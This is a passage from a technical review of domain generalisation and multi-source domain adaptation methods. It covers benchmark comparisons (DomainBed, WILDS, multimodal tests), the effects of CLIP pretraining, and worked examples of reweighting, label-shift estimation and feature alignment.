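MIRO penalises a fine-tuned network for losing information that the pretrained features contained. It gains 1.7 points over pooled ERM with the ImageNet start and 9.5 with OpenCLIP. Switching from the ImageNet start to OpenCLIP adds 1.3 points under pooled ERM and 9.1 under MIRO. Most of the total gain appears only when OpenCLIP and MIRO are used together, so it can't be divided into separate shares for the model and the method. The architectures also differ, so comparing the columns doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

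Ordinary fine-tuning (pooled ERM) lowered OpenCLIP's score by 6 points, though gentler settings might have reduced the loss. The best single method, CLIPood, which averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones and uses the text encoder in its loss, reached 78.1%. That is 12.6 points above pooled ERM but 6.6 above the original model, so almost half of its lead over pooled ERM comes from avoiding the drop caused by fine-tuning. For such models, the zero-shot score belongs alongside pooled ERM as a baseline.

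### Whether the model has already met the domain

A held-out domain is unseen only if it is also missing from the pretraining data, and sketches and clip art are common on the web. Removing near-copies of the test images still leaves millions of other sketches. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed the whole domain instead. They labelled 19,000 images from LAION, a public web collection, and trained classifiers to separate natural photographs from "renditions" such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They extracted 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions from a pool of about 200 million, with thresholds set for 98% precision. They then trained CLIP from scratch on different mixtures of the two and tested it on cleaned versions of the usual benchmarks.

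| 57 million training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When CLIP was trained without renditions, it lost more than half of its accuracy on them but none on natural images. The proportion lost stayed about the same as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect this to hold for larger training sets, but they could not test it.

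The experiment removes every kind of rendition at once, so it doesn't separate the effect of seeing sketches from the effect of seeing many styles. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained smaller CLIP models to separate the two. Accuracy on sketches was 19.5% after training on natural images alone, 30.1% after adding paintings, clip art and other styles but no sketches, and 44.3% when training included sketches of the tested classes. About two fifths of the gain therefore came from other styles, which is real domain generalisation. Adding other styles did not help with quickdraw, a set of very crude line drawings.

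Partial exposure could even reduce accuracy. When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of some DomainNet classes to the training data and tested on the others, accuracy fell from 30.1% to 28.1%, probably because the model had learned to assign any sketch to one of the classes it had seen sketched. Accuracy rose to 36.9% when the added sketches were of classes that weren't possible answers in the test.

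Teterwak and colleagues examined how pretraining relates to accuracy on DomainBed's test images. The presence of a very similar image in LAION only weakly predicted accuracy after fine-tuning. Alignment, the similarity between an image's embedding and that of its correct label before fine-tuning, predicted it much better. They discarded images with alignment below 0.15, where many labels were wrong, and those above 0.4, which often contained the label as written text, then split the rest at 0.21.

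| Model | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, zero-shot | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Pooled ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Trained with target labels | 91.0% | 75.8% |

The researchers conclude that DG methods mostly exploit pretrained features and learn few new ones. The table supports a weaker conclusion. Poorly aligned images are harder even with target labels, which accounts for about 15 of the 28 points that CLIPood loses on them. CLIPood also beats pooled ERM by 10 points on these images, close to its 14-point lead on the others. And alignment is computed from the correct label, so a low value means that an image is difficult for CLIP, whether or not the pretraining data included similar ones.

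### Tests on less familiar images

Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. On the datasets least like ImageNet, every method that updated the whole network did worse than zero-shot CLIP. They then made CLIP "unlearn" DomainNet by training it until it confused DomainNet images with random noise. This lowered zero-shot accuracy on the 33 datasets from 51.1% to 45.5%, and fine-tuning on ImageNet then reduced it to 43.6%. Adding the adversarial penalty of DANN gave 42.5%. Their own method, which leaves domain information in the encoder and discourages only the final classifier from using it, reached 48.6%. Unlearning also lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by about five points, so it damaged more than the intended domain.

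However, large-scale training can produce robustness to images unlike those in the training data. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 58 models and 19 people on six new distortions too artificial to be common on the web, such as rebuilding a picture from tiles of other pictures. The best models matched or beat the best people. But these distortions leave the correct label unchanged, so the result has no bearing on populations that label differently.

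Tests from 2026 on frozen features are less encouraging. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (2026) trained linear probes on DINOv2, a successor of DINO. Their average F1 score (1 is perfect) was 0.721 when they were trained and tested on the same dataset and 0.451 when they were tested on a different one. The larger model barely outperformed ordinary convolutional networks, which scored 0.719 and 0.436. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), probes on the newer DINOv3 recovered properties of artificial scenes with a correlation of 0.91 within one visual style and 0.65 in another.

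Newer models don't necessarily rely less on context. *Stranger Things* (2026) measured how much worse linear probes do when objects appear without their usual neighbours. The gap was 19.3 for the first DINO, 21.5 for DINOv2 and 23.9 for DINOv3. Augmentation aimed at this weakness reduced DINOv3's gap to 6.0 without changing the frozen network.

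## What comparisons of domain generalisation methods have found

Papers that propose a DG method usually report that it beats pooled ERM. When researchers have trained many methods under the same rules, the leads have mostly been small, and the ranking of methods has varied between datasets.

### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks for the first version of their DomainBed paper, in 2020. They compared pooled ERM with eight specialised methods on seven image datasets, holding out each domain in turn. They tried 20 random settings for each method. They repeated the whole study three times with new settings, data splits and starting weights, so their error bars include chance variation from the search for settings. The table shows accuracy on held-out domains for the settings that did best in validation on source data.

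| Method | All seven datasets | DomainNet | The other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 67.2% | 41.8% | 71.4% |
| Mixup | 67.1% | 39.6% | 71.7% |
| Pooled ERM | 67.0% | 41.2% | 71.3% |
| MLDG | 66.8% | 41.8% | 71.0% |
| MMD penalty | 66.8% | 39.4% | 71.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 38.4% | 71.1% |
| C-DANN | 66.1% | 38.9% | 70.7% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 35.7% | 71.1% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 33.7% | 70.9% |

CORAL's lead of 0.2 points over pooled ERM is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The bottom of the ranking mostly reflects poor results from IRM and Group DRO on DomainNet, the largest collection. On the other six datasets, all nine methods are within a point of one another. Every method scored about 98% on Rotated MNIST and 52% on Colored MNIST, so those two datasets hardly separate the methods.

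Pooled ERM also beat the best published scores on four common datasets. On Office-Home, for example, it scored 67.5%, compared with the published best of 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning explain this. They point out that the same improvements might also help some of the specialised methods.

### Natural shifts in photographs, text, code and molecules

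Most of DomainBed's domains are styles of picture or sources of photographs. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves doubted that such datasets are realistic, because someone who needed to classify cartoons would label a few cartoons. WILDS has more practical tasks and includes text, computer code and molecular graphs. Koh and colleagues used it to compare pooled ERM with CORAL, IRM and Group DRO. The table gives results for five of the ten datasets. Scores are out of 100, but the measures differ between rows.

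| Task and test domains | Pooled ERM, in-distribution | Pooled ERM, out-of-distribution | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species, new cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Activity of molecules, new core structures | 34.4 | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| Code completion, new repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |
| Ratings from review text, new reviewers | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
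| Toxic comments, demographic groups seen in training | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

In the last two rows, the in-distribution score is average accuracy, while the other columns give accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile or for the worst group. The gaps in these rows therefore measure how unequal accuracy is between people, not how much a distribution shift lowers it.

Nine of the ten datasets test on new domains. On eight of these, none of the specialised methods beat pooled ERM, and on the ninth, the animal photographs, only CORAL did. On the tenth dataset, the toxic comments, all three methods beat pooled ERM by about 10 points or more, but the task there was to protect groups already present in the training data.

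Harder test domains don't fully explain the drop in performance. On satellite images, pooled ERM scored 32.3% in its worst region when trained only on earlier years. It scored 48.6% in the same kind of test when Koh and colleagues included some images from the test period in the training data. But WILDS can't show how common such drops are, because it excludes datasets where performance did not fall.

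More recent work on text has found similar results. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests classifiers that detect malicious prompts to language models, holding out whole datasets. Seven remedies, including DANN and several ways of reweighting the data, changed performance by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, which is small compared with the 8.4-point gap on held-out datasets. The worst remedy removed the directions in the model's features that identify the dataset. These overlapped with the directions that identify malicious prompts, so removing them also removed useful information. However, the search for settings was not exhaustive. Nastl and Hardt found a similar result for causal methods on 16 tabular tasks.

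### The multimodal benchmark of 2026

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* repeats the DomainBed comparison for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. The researchers trained 7,402 networks across 95 combinations of source and target domains from six datasets. The tasks were to recognise actions in three kitchens, to recognise actions by people, animals and cartoon characters, to diagnose faults in motors running at different speeds, and to judge sentiment in videos from different cultures.

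Researchers compared pooled ERM with eight specialised methods from 2022 to 2026. For each method, they tried the default settings and ten random alternatives, chose the best settings by validation on source data, and averaged the results over three random seeds. The table shows the results for training on several sources to recognise actions from video and sound. A developer can't know in advance which method will perform best, so the average of all eight is a fairer guide than the best result.

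| Task | Pooled ERM | Average of the eight | Best of the eight | Trained on the target's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions | 59.8% | 62.7% | 64.9% (MBCD) | 71.1% |
| People, animals and cartoons | 68.9% | 69.6% | 71.0% (MOOSA) | 92.8% |
| Motor faults | 69.9% | 73.2% | 78.2% (MOOSA) | 99.9% |
| Sentiment | 65.6% | 64.3% | 66.6% (MOOSA) | 75.2% |

The paper concludes that specialised methods offer only marginal gains. That fits two of the tasks but understates the results on kitchens and motors. The benchmark has ten multi-source comparisons of average accuracy across all the combinations of inputs, and three methods, MOOSA, CMRF and JAT, beat pooled ERM in every one. MOOSA adds training tasks that need no labels, such as reconstructing one kind of input from another. CMRF searches for flat minima that suit all the inputs, and JAT uses gradient reversal to remove domain information.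 Eight of the ten comparisons use the same two video datasets, so the ten results are not independent.

Random variation explains some of the differences between methods. On people, animals and cartoons, MOOSA led pooled ERM by 2.0 points, and the standard deviations between seeds were 1.3 and 1.6 points. Still, MOOSA ranked first or second of the nine methods with every seed, and pooled ERM ranked fifth to seventh, so the lead is probably real for convolutional encoders. But when the researchers replaced these encoders with transformers, MOOSA scored about a point below pooled ERM on both video datasets. The best method with transformers led pooled ERM by 1.5 points on one dataset and 0.7 on the other.

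Success on one task also does little to predict success on another. MBCD, which trains a network with some inputs randomly missing, was best on kitchen actions and worst on motor faults. Blur in the video lowered accuracy by 8 to 13 points and changed the methods' ranking, with one falling from second to seventh.

Adding source domains improved pooled ERM more than switching to a specialised method did. Going from one source kitchen to two raised its accuracy by 8.5 points, from 51.3% to 59.8%, while the best specialised method added 5.1 points. For motor faults, going from one source to three added 27.3 points, while the best method added 8.3. The paper recommends that developers prioritise varied sources over the choice of algorithm. However, more sources also meant more data, so these figures don't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Adding a sixth hospital to five will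 also probably help less than adding a second to one. In Rahman and colleagues' glaucoma experiments, adding a second dataset brought no reliable gain.

The choice of pretrained model made an even larger difference, but did not always improve accuracy. With no training on the source domains, CLIP scored 91.1% on people, animals and cartoons, 20 points above the best specialised method, but 33.0% on kitchen actions, far below pooled ERM. The kitchen clips show fine-grained actions from the wearer's viewpoint, and general pretraining on captions seems to prepare a model poorly for them.

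### DomainBed scores today

Researchers still use DomainBed's datasets, but their tables often combine scores from different experiments. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) reports 44.0% for pooled ERM on DomainNet, higher than 17 specialised methods. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports 40.9%. Both tables have identical averages for IRM, Group DRO, Mixup and MLDG, so only the baseline differs. The higher baseline moves pooled ERM from slightly behind MLDG (41.2%) to well ahead of it.

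PACS has the same problem. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026), which takes its scores from earlier papers, reports 86.2% for CORAL and 85.5% for pooled ERM. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* reports the opposite order, with 83.5% for CORAL and 83.8% for pooled ERM. On Office-Home, *DSP-Reg* (2026) reports 67.6% for pooled ERM, while *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports 66.5%. A lead of a point or two over a baseline score copied from another paper is therefore weak evidence that a method is better.

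Some newer methods have larger leads over pooled ERM. In the 2026 table where pooled ERM scores 83.8%, SAGM, which looks for flat minima, scores 86.4%. GMoE, which sends different parts of an image through different sub-networks, scores 87.3%. GMoE also changes the architecture, so its lead is not due to the training method alone. On sketches, it scores 76.7%, slightly below pooled ERM's 77.1%.

The starting weights also complicate these scores. Yu and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet's labels already contain information about the test domain, most clearly when that domain resembles ImageNet. Training from scratch would avoid this, but PACS and VLCS, another DomainBed collection, are too small for it. Son and colleagues found that the domains within each of the usual benchmarks lie close together, and they think these benchmarks are no longer hard enough for models as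 large as CLIP.

### Tuning and the number of domains

One possible reason pooled ERM does so well is that the other methods need settings that validation on source data can't find. The oracle results in DomainBed can be used to test this. On Colored MNIST, IRM has a large lead under oracle selection, which shows that tuning is the obstacle there. On the other six datasets, pooled ERM averages 70.7% under oracle selection, compared with 71.0% for CORAL, the best method, and about 69% for IRM. Better tuning would not have changed the ranking much on those datasets, unless the 20 settings tried were too few.

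A shortage of domains doesn't explain the results either. Theory suggests that five source domains are too few for many methods, and most of DomainBed's datasets have fewer than five. But pooled ERM still came first on the WILDS review and code datasets, whose training sets each contain more than 5,000 domains.

The kind of domain may matter more than the number of domains. In the coloured-digit experiment from *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* described earlier, adding a second domain with misleading colours removed most of the gap between the worst domain and the median. Replacing that second domain with one in which colour predicted the label correctly 70% of the time did not, even though the number of domains was the same.

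### One classifier for every domain

Zhu and colleagues think that pooled ERM is hard to beat on the usual benchmarks because the same classifier is best in every domain. On language and image tasks with posterior drift, they found that a model that also took information about the domain as input beat pooled ERM.

The WILDS results fit the first part of this argument. Where Koh and colleagues could mix test-domain data into the training set, one model did well on both old and new domains, so a suitable single classifier exists. Pooled ERM did not find it when trained on the source domains alone. CORAL and IRM are also meant to find a single classifier that works everywhere, and its existence doesn't explain why they fail to beat pooled ERM. Explaining that requires looking at which features improve benchmark scores.

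### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's out-of-distribution accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy. The probit scale they used converts a percentage into the matching point on a standard normal distribution, so that 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale the models often lay close to a straight line. For satellite images, the line explained 98% of the variance between models. For animal photographs, it explained 88% among pretrained models and 54% among models trained from scratch. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data mostly moved it along the line.

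Suppose the line lies one unit below equality, so that a model with 97.7% accuracy on the sources has 84.1% on the target. A penalty that lowers source accuracy by 4.4 points, to 93.3%, then lowers target accuracy by 15 points, to 69.1%, unless it also moves the model above the line. Pooled ERM optimises source performance directly, so it has an advantage on such datasets. But the line describes only the models that Miller and colleagues tested, and they leave open whether other training methods could produce models above it.

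Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, support the earlier argument that standard datasets lack cues that become misleading in the new domain. In most of the leading datasets they audited, models that are more accurate on the sources also tend to be more accurate on the target, which suggests that relying on such cues does little harm there. *Spawrious* (2023) similarly criticises DomainBed and WILDS. In the WILDS satellite images, for example, label frequencies differ between Africa and other regions, but the test images differ from the training images mainly in being taken years later, which does not reverse the correlation between region and label.

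Results on Camelyon17 show that poor benchmarks can't fully explain why domain generalisation methods have improved so little on pooled ERM. Accuracy on the training hospitals doesn't reliably predict accuracy on the test hospital in this dataset. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% on the test hospital, so a method that reliably found the better models could have made a large gain. But Koh and colleagues measured 68.4% for Group DRO, 64.2% for IRM and 59.5% for CORAL, compared with 70.3% for pooled ERM. The standard deviations between runs were 6 to 8 points, so the order is uncertain, but there is no sign of a large gain.

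Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that label noise combined with irrelevant features can also make the relation between source accuracy and accuracy elsewhere negative, so that the models with the highest source accuracy do worst elsewhere. When labels come from error-prone records, the best model on the sources may therefore not transfer best.

### When a misleading cue matters

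Source and target accuracy can also be positively related across the whole target but negatively related on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained hundreds to thousands of models per dataset. They searched each target for examples on which models with higher source accuracy did worse, and checked the result on models not used in the search.

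On chest radiographs from a hospital system absent from training, the correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.86, but it was −0.60 on a subset containing 77% of those radiographs. The share labelled as having no finding was almost the same in the subset as in the full set, so the search for this subset had not just picked out one class. More accurate models did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. Subsets with a clearly negative correlation made up at most 40% of the images from Camelyon17's test hospital and 6% of the PACS sketches.

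These percentages show that a higher average can come with lower accuracy for a large group. They don't estimate how many patients a better model would harm, because the search uses target labels and deliberately looks for failures. The experiment did not test whether any DG method does better for that large group.

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) adds an artificial cue to clinical data. The cue predicts the outcome in training, but its association with the outcome is reversed in the test domain. Specialised methods significantly outperformed pooled ERM only when the cue was so strong that pooled ERM did worse than chance. Even then, they performed far worse than a model trained on data without the cue.

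Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that the best methods on one benchmark often do poorly on another. They advise developers to choose a method by its results on the benchmark most like their own problem. For a developer with labelled data from several hospitals, the closest available benchmark is usually a leave-one-hospital-out test on that data.

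## Adapting to a target population from its unlabelled data

The target's unlabelled records don't show how its labels depend on the covariates, so every MSDA method relies on an assumption to infer this relationship. Only some of these assumptions have consequences that a developer can check on the unlabelled records.

### Weighting the source models for each record

One assumption is that the target is a mixture of the sources. For such targets, Mansour and colleagues weighted each source's model by how common the input is in that source, as described earlier, but they gave no algorithm for finding the weights. Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2018), in *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation*, supplied one. With p source models h_k and input distributions D_k, their combined prediction is

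$$h_z(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{z_kD_k(x)+\eta\,U(x)/p}{\sum_j z_jD_j(x)+\eta\,U(x)}\;h_k(x)$$

The weights z_k add up to 1, U is the uniform distribution over inputs, and η is a small constant. Where no source has data, only the η terms remain and the rule becomes a plain average.

In the earlier example of two hospitals with one type of patient each, every fixed average of the two models has a mean absolute error of 0.5 on an equal mix of patients. With η close to zero, the weighted rule still reduces this error to 0.

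To find z, Hoffman and colleagues look for weights under which no source's loss exceeds the z-weighted average of the source losses. If each model has a loss of at most ε on its own source, and labels are consistent across sources, then this average is at most ε because the loss is convex. The loss on each source, and on any mixture of them, is therefore also at most ε. The search uses a few labelled records from each source (200 images in one experiment) and none from the target. In MSDA, a developer can instead find the mixture of sources that best fits the target's unlabelled records and use its proportions as z. The densities D_k are hard to estimate for images, but the rule mainly uses their ratios, which can be estimated directly by training a classifier to predict which source a record came from.

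The table shows the error on a mixture of reviews of four kinds of product, and the average accuracy on two image tasks.

| Method | Review ratings, squared error | Digits | Office objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average of the source models | 1.74 | 84.0% | 81.6% |
| Weighted by input | 1.61 | 94.7% | 84.7% |
| One network trained on the pooled data | – | 94.6% | 83.6% |

Weighting the models by input performed about as well as pooling the records, so it is most useful when hospitals can share models but not records. Every test set was a source or a mixture of sources, so the results don't show how the rule performs on a new population.

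Outside the mixtures, the guarantee weakens gradually. If no kind of record is more than c times as common in the target as in the closest mixture, and records are still labelled in the same way, the loss is at most cε, which is 0.15 when ε = 0.05 and c = 3. Hoffman and colleagues have a bound based on the Rényi divergence, which depends on the whole distribution of these ratios. *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Renyi Divergence* (2012) had already compared the rule's error with this divergence on artificial data. A developer can check the mixture assumption by counting the target records that would be very unusual in every source. If a fifth of the target records are rarer, in every source, than 99% of that source's held-out records, the target is not a mixture.

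### Deciding how much each dataset should count

A developer can also give each dataset a single weight in pooled training. Covariates show which sources have similar patients, but the right weight also depends on how similarly the sources label them. Suppose the aim is to estimate a mean in the target. A source has n records, its mean differs from the target's by δ, and people vary with variance σ². Each source record should then count as

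$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+n\delta^2}$$

of a labelled target record. With σ² = 1 and δ = 0.1, a source of 1,000 records is worth 91 target records in total, and a source of 10,000 is worth 99. More source data therefore still helps, though very little.

*Unified Optimization of Source Weights and Transfer Quantities in Multi-Source Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result, that using every source record is optimal once the weights are right. With ten labelled target examples per class, its method, UOWQ, improved average accuracy over strong baselines by 1.3% on DomainNet and 1.4% on Office-Home. But UOWQ needs target labels to estimate the equivalent of δ, so it doesn't solve MSDA as defined here. Of the nine methods the paper compares in a table, only DATE works without target labels. *Multi-Source Prediction-Powered Inference* (Li, Jiang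 and Zhang, 2026) weights sources to make confidence regions smaller, and also relies on labelled target data.

### Reweighting records under covariate shift

If the probability of Y given X is the same everywhere, the expected loss in the target T equals a weighted loss on the pooled sources S:

$$\mathbb{E}_T\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_S\big[w(X)\,\ell(f(X),Y)\big],\qquad w(x)=\frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)}$$

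Importance weighting trains the model on source records weighted by w, the ratio of target to source density. To estimate w, one can train a classifier to tell target records from source records, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a source record probability c of coming from the target, the record's weight is c/(1 − c). Kernel mean matching instead chooses the weights directly, making the weighted mean of the source records in the kernel's feature space as close as possible to the mean of the target records.

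Suppose 20% of source patients and 50% of target patients are severe cases. Severe patients get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and mild ones 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The weighting helps a model that is too simple to fit both groups well, because it moves the model's errors to patients who are rarer in the target than in the source. A model that already predicts correctly for both groups gains nothing. A network that fits its training data perfectly also gains little because, as Sagawa and colleagues noted, there is no loss left to reweight.

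Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², a common measure of how much information is left after weighting. For 10,000 source records with the weights above, it is 6,400. If only 1% of source patients were severe, it would be about 400, and the model would depend heavily on those 100 patients.

The method fails where the sources have no data. Suppose no source hospital treats children, who make up 30% of the target's patients. No finite weight can represent them, so the weighted loss covers only adults. If the model is wrong for 10% of adults, its total error in the target could be between 7% and 37%. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rule this out in *Domain-Adapted Diffusion Models for Conditional Independence Testing* by assuming that the target's density never exceeds a constant times the weighted density of the sources.

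Unlabelled data can reveal missing overlap, but not a change in P(Y | X). Correct weights average 1 over the source records if the sources cover the whole target population, but only 0.7 in the example with children. A few very large weights, or a classifier that separates target from source almost perfectly, can also indicate missing overlap.

In the review experiment of Hoffman and colleagues, the importance-weighting baseline, kernel mean matching, had a higher squared error than an equal average of the source models on all eleven test sets, although it was the only method that used the target's unlabelled reviews. The weights were probably hard to estimate with 2,500 word counts as covariates and 2,000 reviews per product. This is only one experiment, and the people who ran it designed a competing method.

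### Estimating the target's label frequencies

Under label shift, a classifier's true and false positive rates are the same in every domain, since they depend only on the distribution of X given Y. The share of target patients for whom it predicts disease therefore reveals how many have it. Suppose the true positive rate is 0.9, the false positive rate is 0.1, and the classifier predicts disease for 26% of the target's patients. If the prevalence is π, then

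$$0.26=0.9\,\pi+0.1\,(1-\pi),\qquad \pi=\frac{0.26-0.1}{0.9-0.1}=0.20$$

With more than two labels, the same calculation uses a matrix C, whose entry C_ij is the probability of predicting label i when the true label is j. If q lists the frequencies of the predicted labels in the target, the true frequencies are C⁻¹q. Lipton, Wang and Smola developed this approach in 2018 for "black box" classifiers. It needs only the classifier's outputs.

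The developer then applies the Bayes' rule correction given earlier or retrains with the source records weighted by label.

The prevalence estimate becomes unstable when the classifier is weak, because the calculation divides by the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates. With 1,000 target patients and a prevalence of 20%, the standard error from sampling those patients is 1.7 percentage points if the rates are 0.9 and 0.1, and 7.8 points if they are 0.6 and 0.4.

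A violated assumption causes larger mistakes. If the target's scanner raises the false positive rate to 0.2 and the true prevalence is still 20%, the classifier predicts disease for 34% of patients and the estimate comes out at 30%. Several checks can expose this:

- The true and false positive rates should agree across the source hospitals, where labels are available.
- Different cut-offs on the predicted risk should give the same prevalence in the target, and none should give a negative one.
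- After the developer reweights the source records to the estimated label frequencies, a classifier should be unable to tell them from target records.

The radiographs that Zech and colleagues studied would fail the last check, because a network could almost always identify the hospital system they came from. But two hospitals with identical patients and different admission rules would pass all three checks. The classifier would make the same predictions in both, so the estimated admission rate for the target would be the source's rate.

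### Aligning the source and target features

DANN and CORAL, described earlier as ways to match the source domains with one another, were first developed to match a source domain with the target. Both assume that there is a representation in which the domains have similar distributions and the same classifier works in all of them.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Multiple Source Domain Adaptation with Adversarial Learning*, extended DANN to several sources. Their bound on target error follows the Ben-David bound, but uses the largest source error and the largest distance between any source and the target. Their method, MDAN, trains one domain classifier per source to tell that source from the target. Let R_i be the label loss on source i, and E_i the lowest error that its domain classifier can reach on the features. The "hard" and "soft" versions of MDAN minimise

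$$\max_i\,(R_i-E_i)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac1\gamma\log\sum_i\exp\big(\gamma(R_i-E_i)\big)$$

Gradient reversal makes the features harder for the domain classifiers, which raises E_i.

Suppose three sources have losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and their domain classifiers err on 50%, 10% and 40% of records. Subtracting each error rate from the loss gives −0.4, 0 and −0.1. The hard version updates the network for the second source only. The soft version with γ = 1 gives the three sources weights of 26%, 39% and 35%. The second source gets the most weight because it is the easiest to tell from the target, so a very dissimilar source can dominate training. Weighting by similarity would give the second source the least weight.

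Soft MDAN scored an average of 82.7% across three digit datasets used as targets, compared with 78.4% for DANN on the pooled sources and 75.7% for pooled ERM. On one target, DANN did worse than pooled ERM. Zhao and colleagues also counted vehicles in images from city cameras, adding source cameras in order of their measured distance from the target camera. For one target, soft MDAN's average error fell from 1.71 vehicles per image with two sources to 1.19 with five, then rose to 1.30 with seven. For another, it fell from 2.34 with two sources to 1.46 with six, then rose to 1.51 with seven. Zhao and colleagues attribute the rises to dissimilar cameras, but they are small and come from only two targets.

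M3SDA, by Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, needs no domain classifiers. It compares the mean of each feature, and the mean of its square, across all the domains. Writing m_i^{(1)} and m_i^{(2)} for these two lists of means in source i, and m_T for those in the target, it minimises

$$\sum_i R_i+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{2}\left[\frac1N\sum_i\big\lVert m_i^{(k)}-m_T^{(k)}\big\rVert+\binom N2^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\big\lVert m_i^{(k)}-m_j^{(k)}\big\rVert\right]$$

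The last term aligns the sources with one another. By the triangle inequality, two sources can both be close to the target only if they are close to each other. Each source has its own classifier, and the final prediction is a weighted average of their outputs.

Peng and colleagues concede that matching the features may not align P(Y | X). Their second version, M3SDA-β, gives each source two classifiers and alternates three steps:

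1. Train the features and all the classifiers on the labelled source data.
2. Hold the features fixed and train each pair of classifiers to disagree on target records while staying accurate on their source.
3. Hold the classifiers fixed and train the features to reduce the disagreement.

If two classifiers fit the same source well but disagree on a target record, that record is unlike the source data, and the third step moves it closer. *Towards Robust Deep Learning-based Rumex Obtusifolius Detection from Drone Images* (2026), which uses the method to detect a weed, describes these steps as aligning P(Y | X). That is true only if the classifiers' shared answer is correct, and the steps don't test this. Two classifiers trained on data from a hospital with a different admission rule can agree on every target patient and still be wrong.

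On DomainNet, which Peng and colleagues built for this study, average accuracy was 32.9% for pooled ERM, 41.5% for M3SDA and 42.6% for M3SDA-β. The weights used to average the classifiers' predictions came from each source's accuracy on the target, which requires target labels. With equal weights, M3SDA scored 40.8%. Pooled ERM later reached 41.2% on DomainNet in DomainBed, without any target records. The training settings differed, but much of M3SDA's lead may be due to a weak baseline. When the target was quickdraw, a set of crude line drawings, adaptation roughly halved accuracy, from 13.3% for pooled ERM to 6.3% for M3SDA-β.

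Methods can also align the images themselves. *More is Better* (2024), a survey of MSDA with neural networks, describes methods that use a generator to alter each source's images until they are indistinguishable from the target's. If tumours are more common in the source than in the target, the generator can match the target more closely by erasing some of them, which leaves those images with the wrong labels.

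Matching features has the same problem. As shown earlier, if the features match perfectly, the model must predict each label at the same rate in every domain. If 34% of source patients and 1% of target patients have pneumonia, stronger alignment pushes the share of positive predictions in the target towards 34%. The developer can watch this share as λ increases and compare it with the label-shift estimate or the hospital's overall rate, if known. A domain classifier that can only guess doesn't show that the model's predictions are correct. If half the patients are sick in both hospitals, the features can match perfectly with sick target patients aligned to healthy source patients and healthy to sick, which makes every prediction in the target wrong.

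### Training on predicted labels

Pseudo-labelling uses a source-trained model to label the target records, then trains on those labels as if they were real. It assumes that the first predictions are mostly right and that patients with the same label form a cluster. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Multi-Label Image Classification* (2026) describes SHOT, a method that gives each target record the label of the nearest class centroid, which is the average position of a class in feature space. SHOT needs the source model but not the source data, which is useful because licences often forbid passing on medical images.

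Suppose a blood measurement averages 0 in healthy patients and 4 in sick ones in the sources, so the model's cut-off is 2. The target population's laboratory reads 1.5 higher, which puts the averages at 1.5 and 5.5. With a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group, the old cut-off misclassifies 16% of healthy patients as sick. The patients classified as healthy average 1.36. If half of all patients are sick, those classified as sick average 5.06. The midpoint of these two averages, the class centroids, is 3.2. Moving the cut-off there removes almost all the errors.

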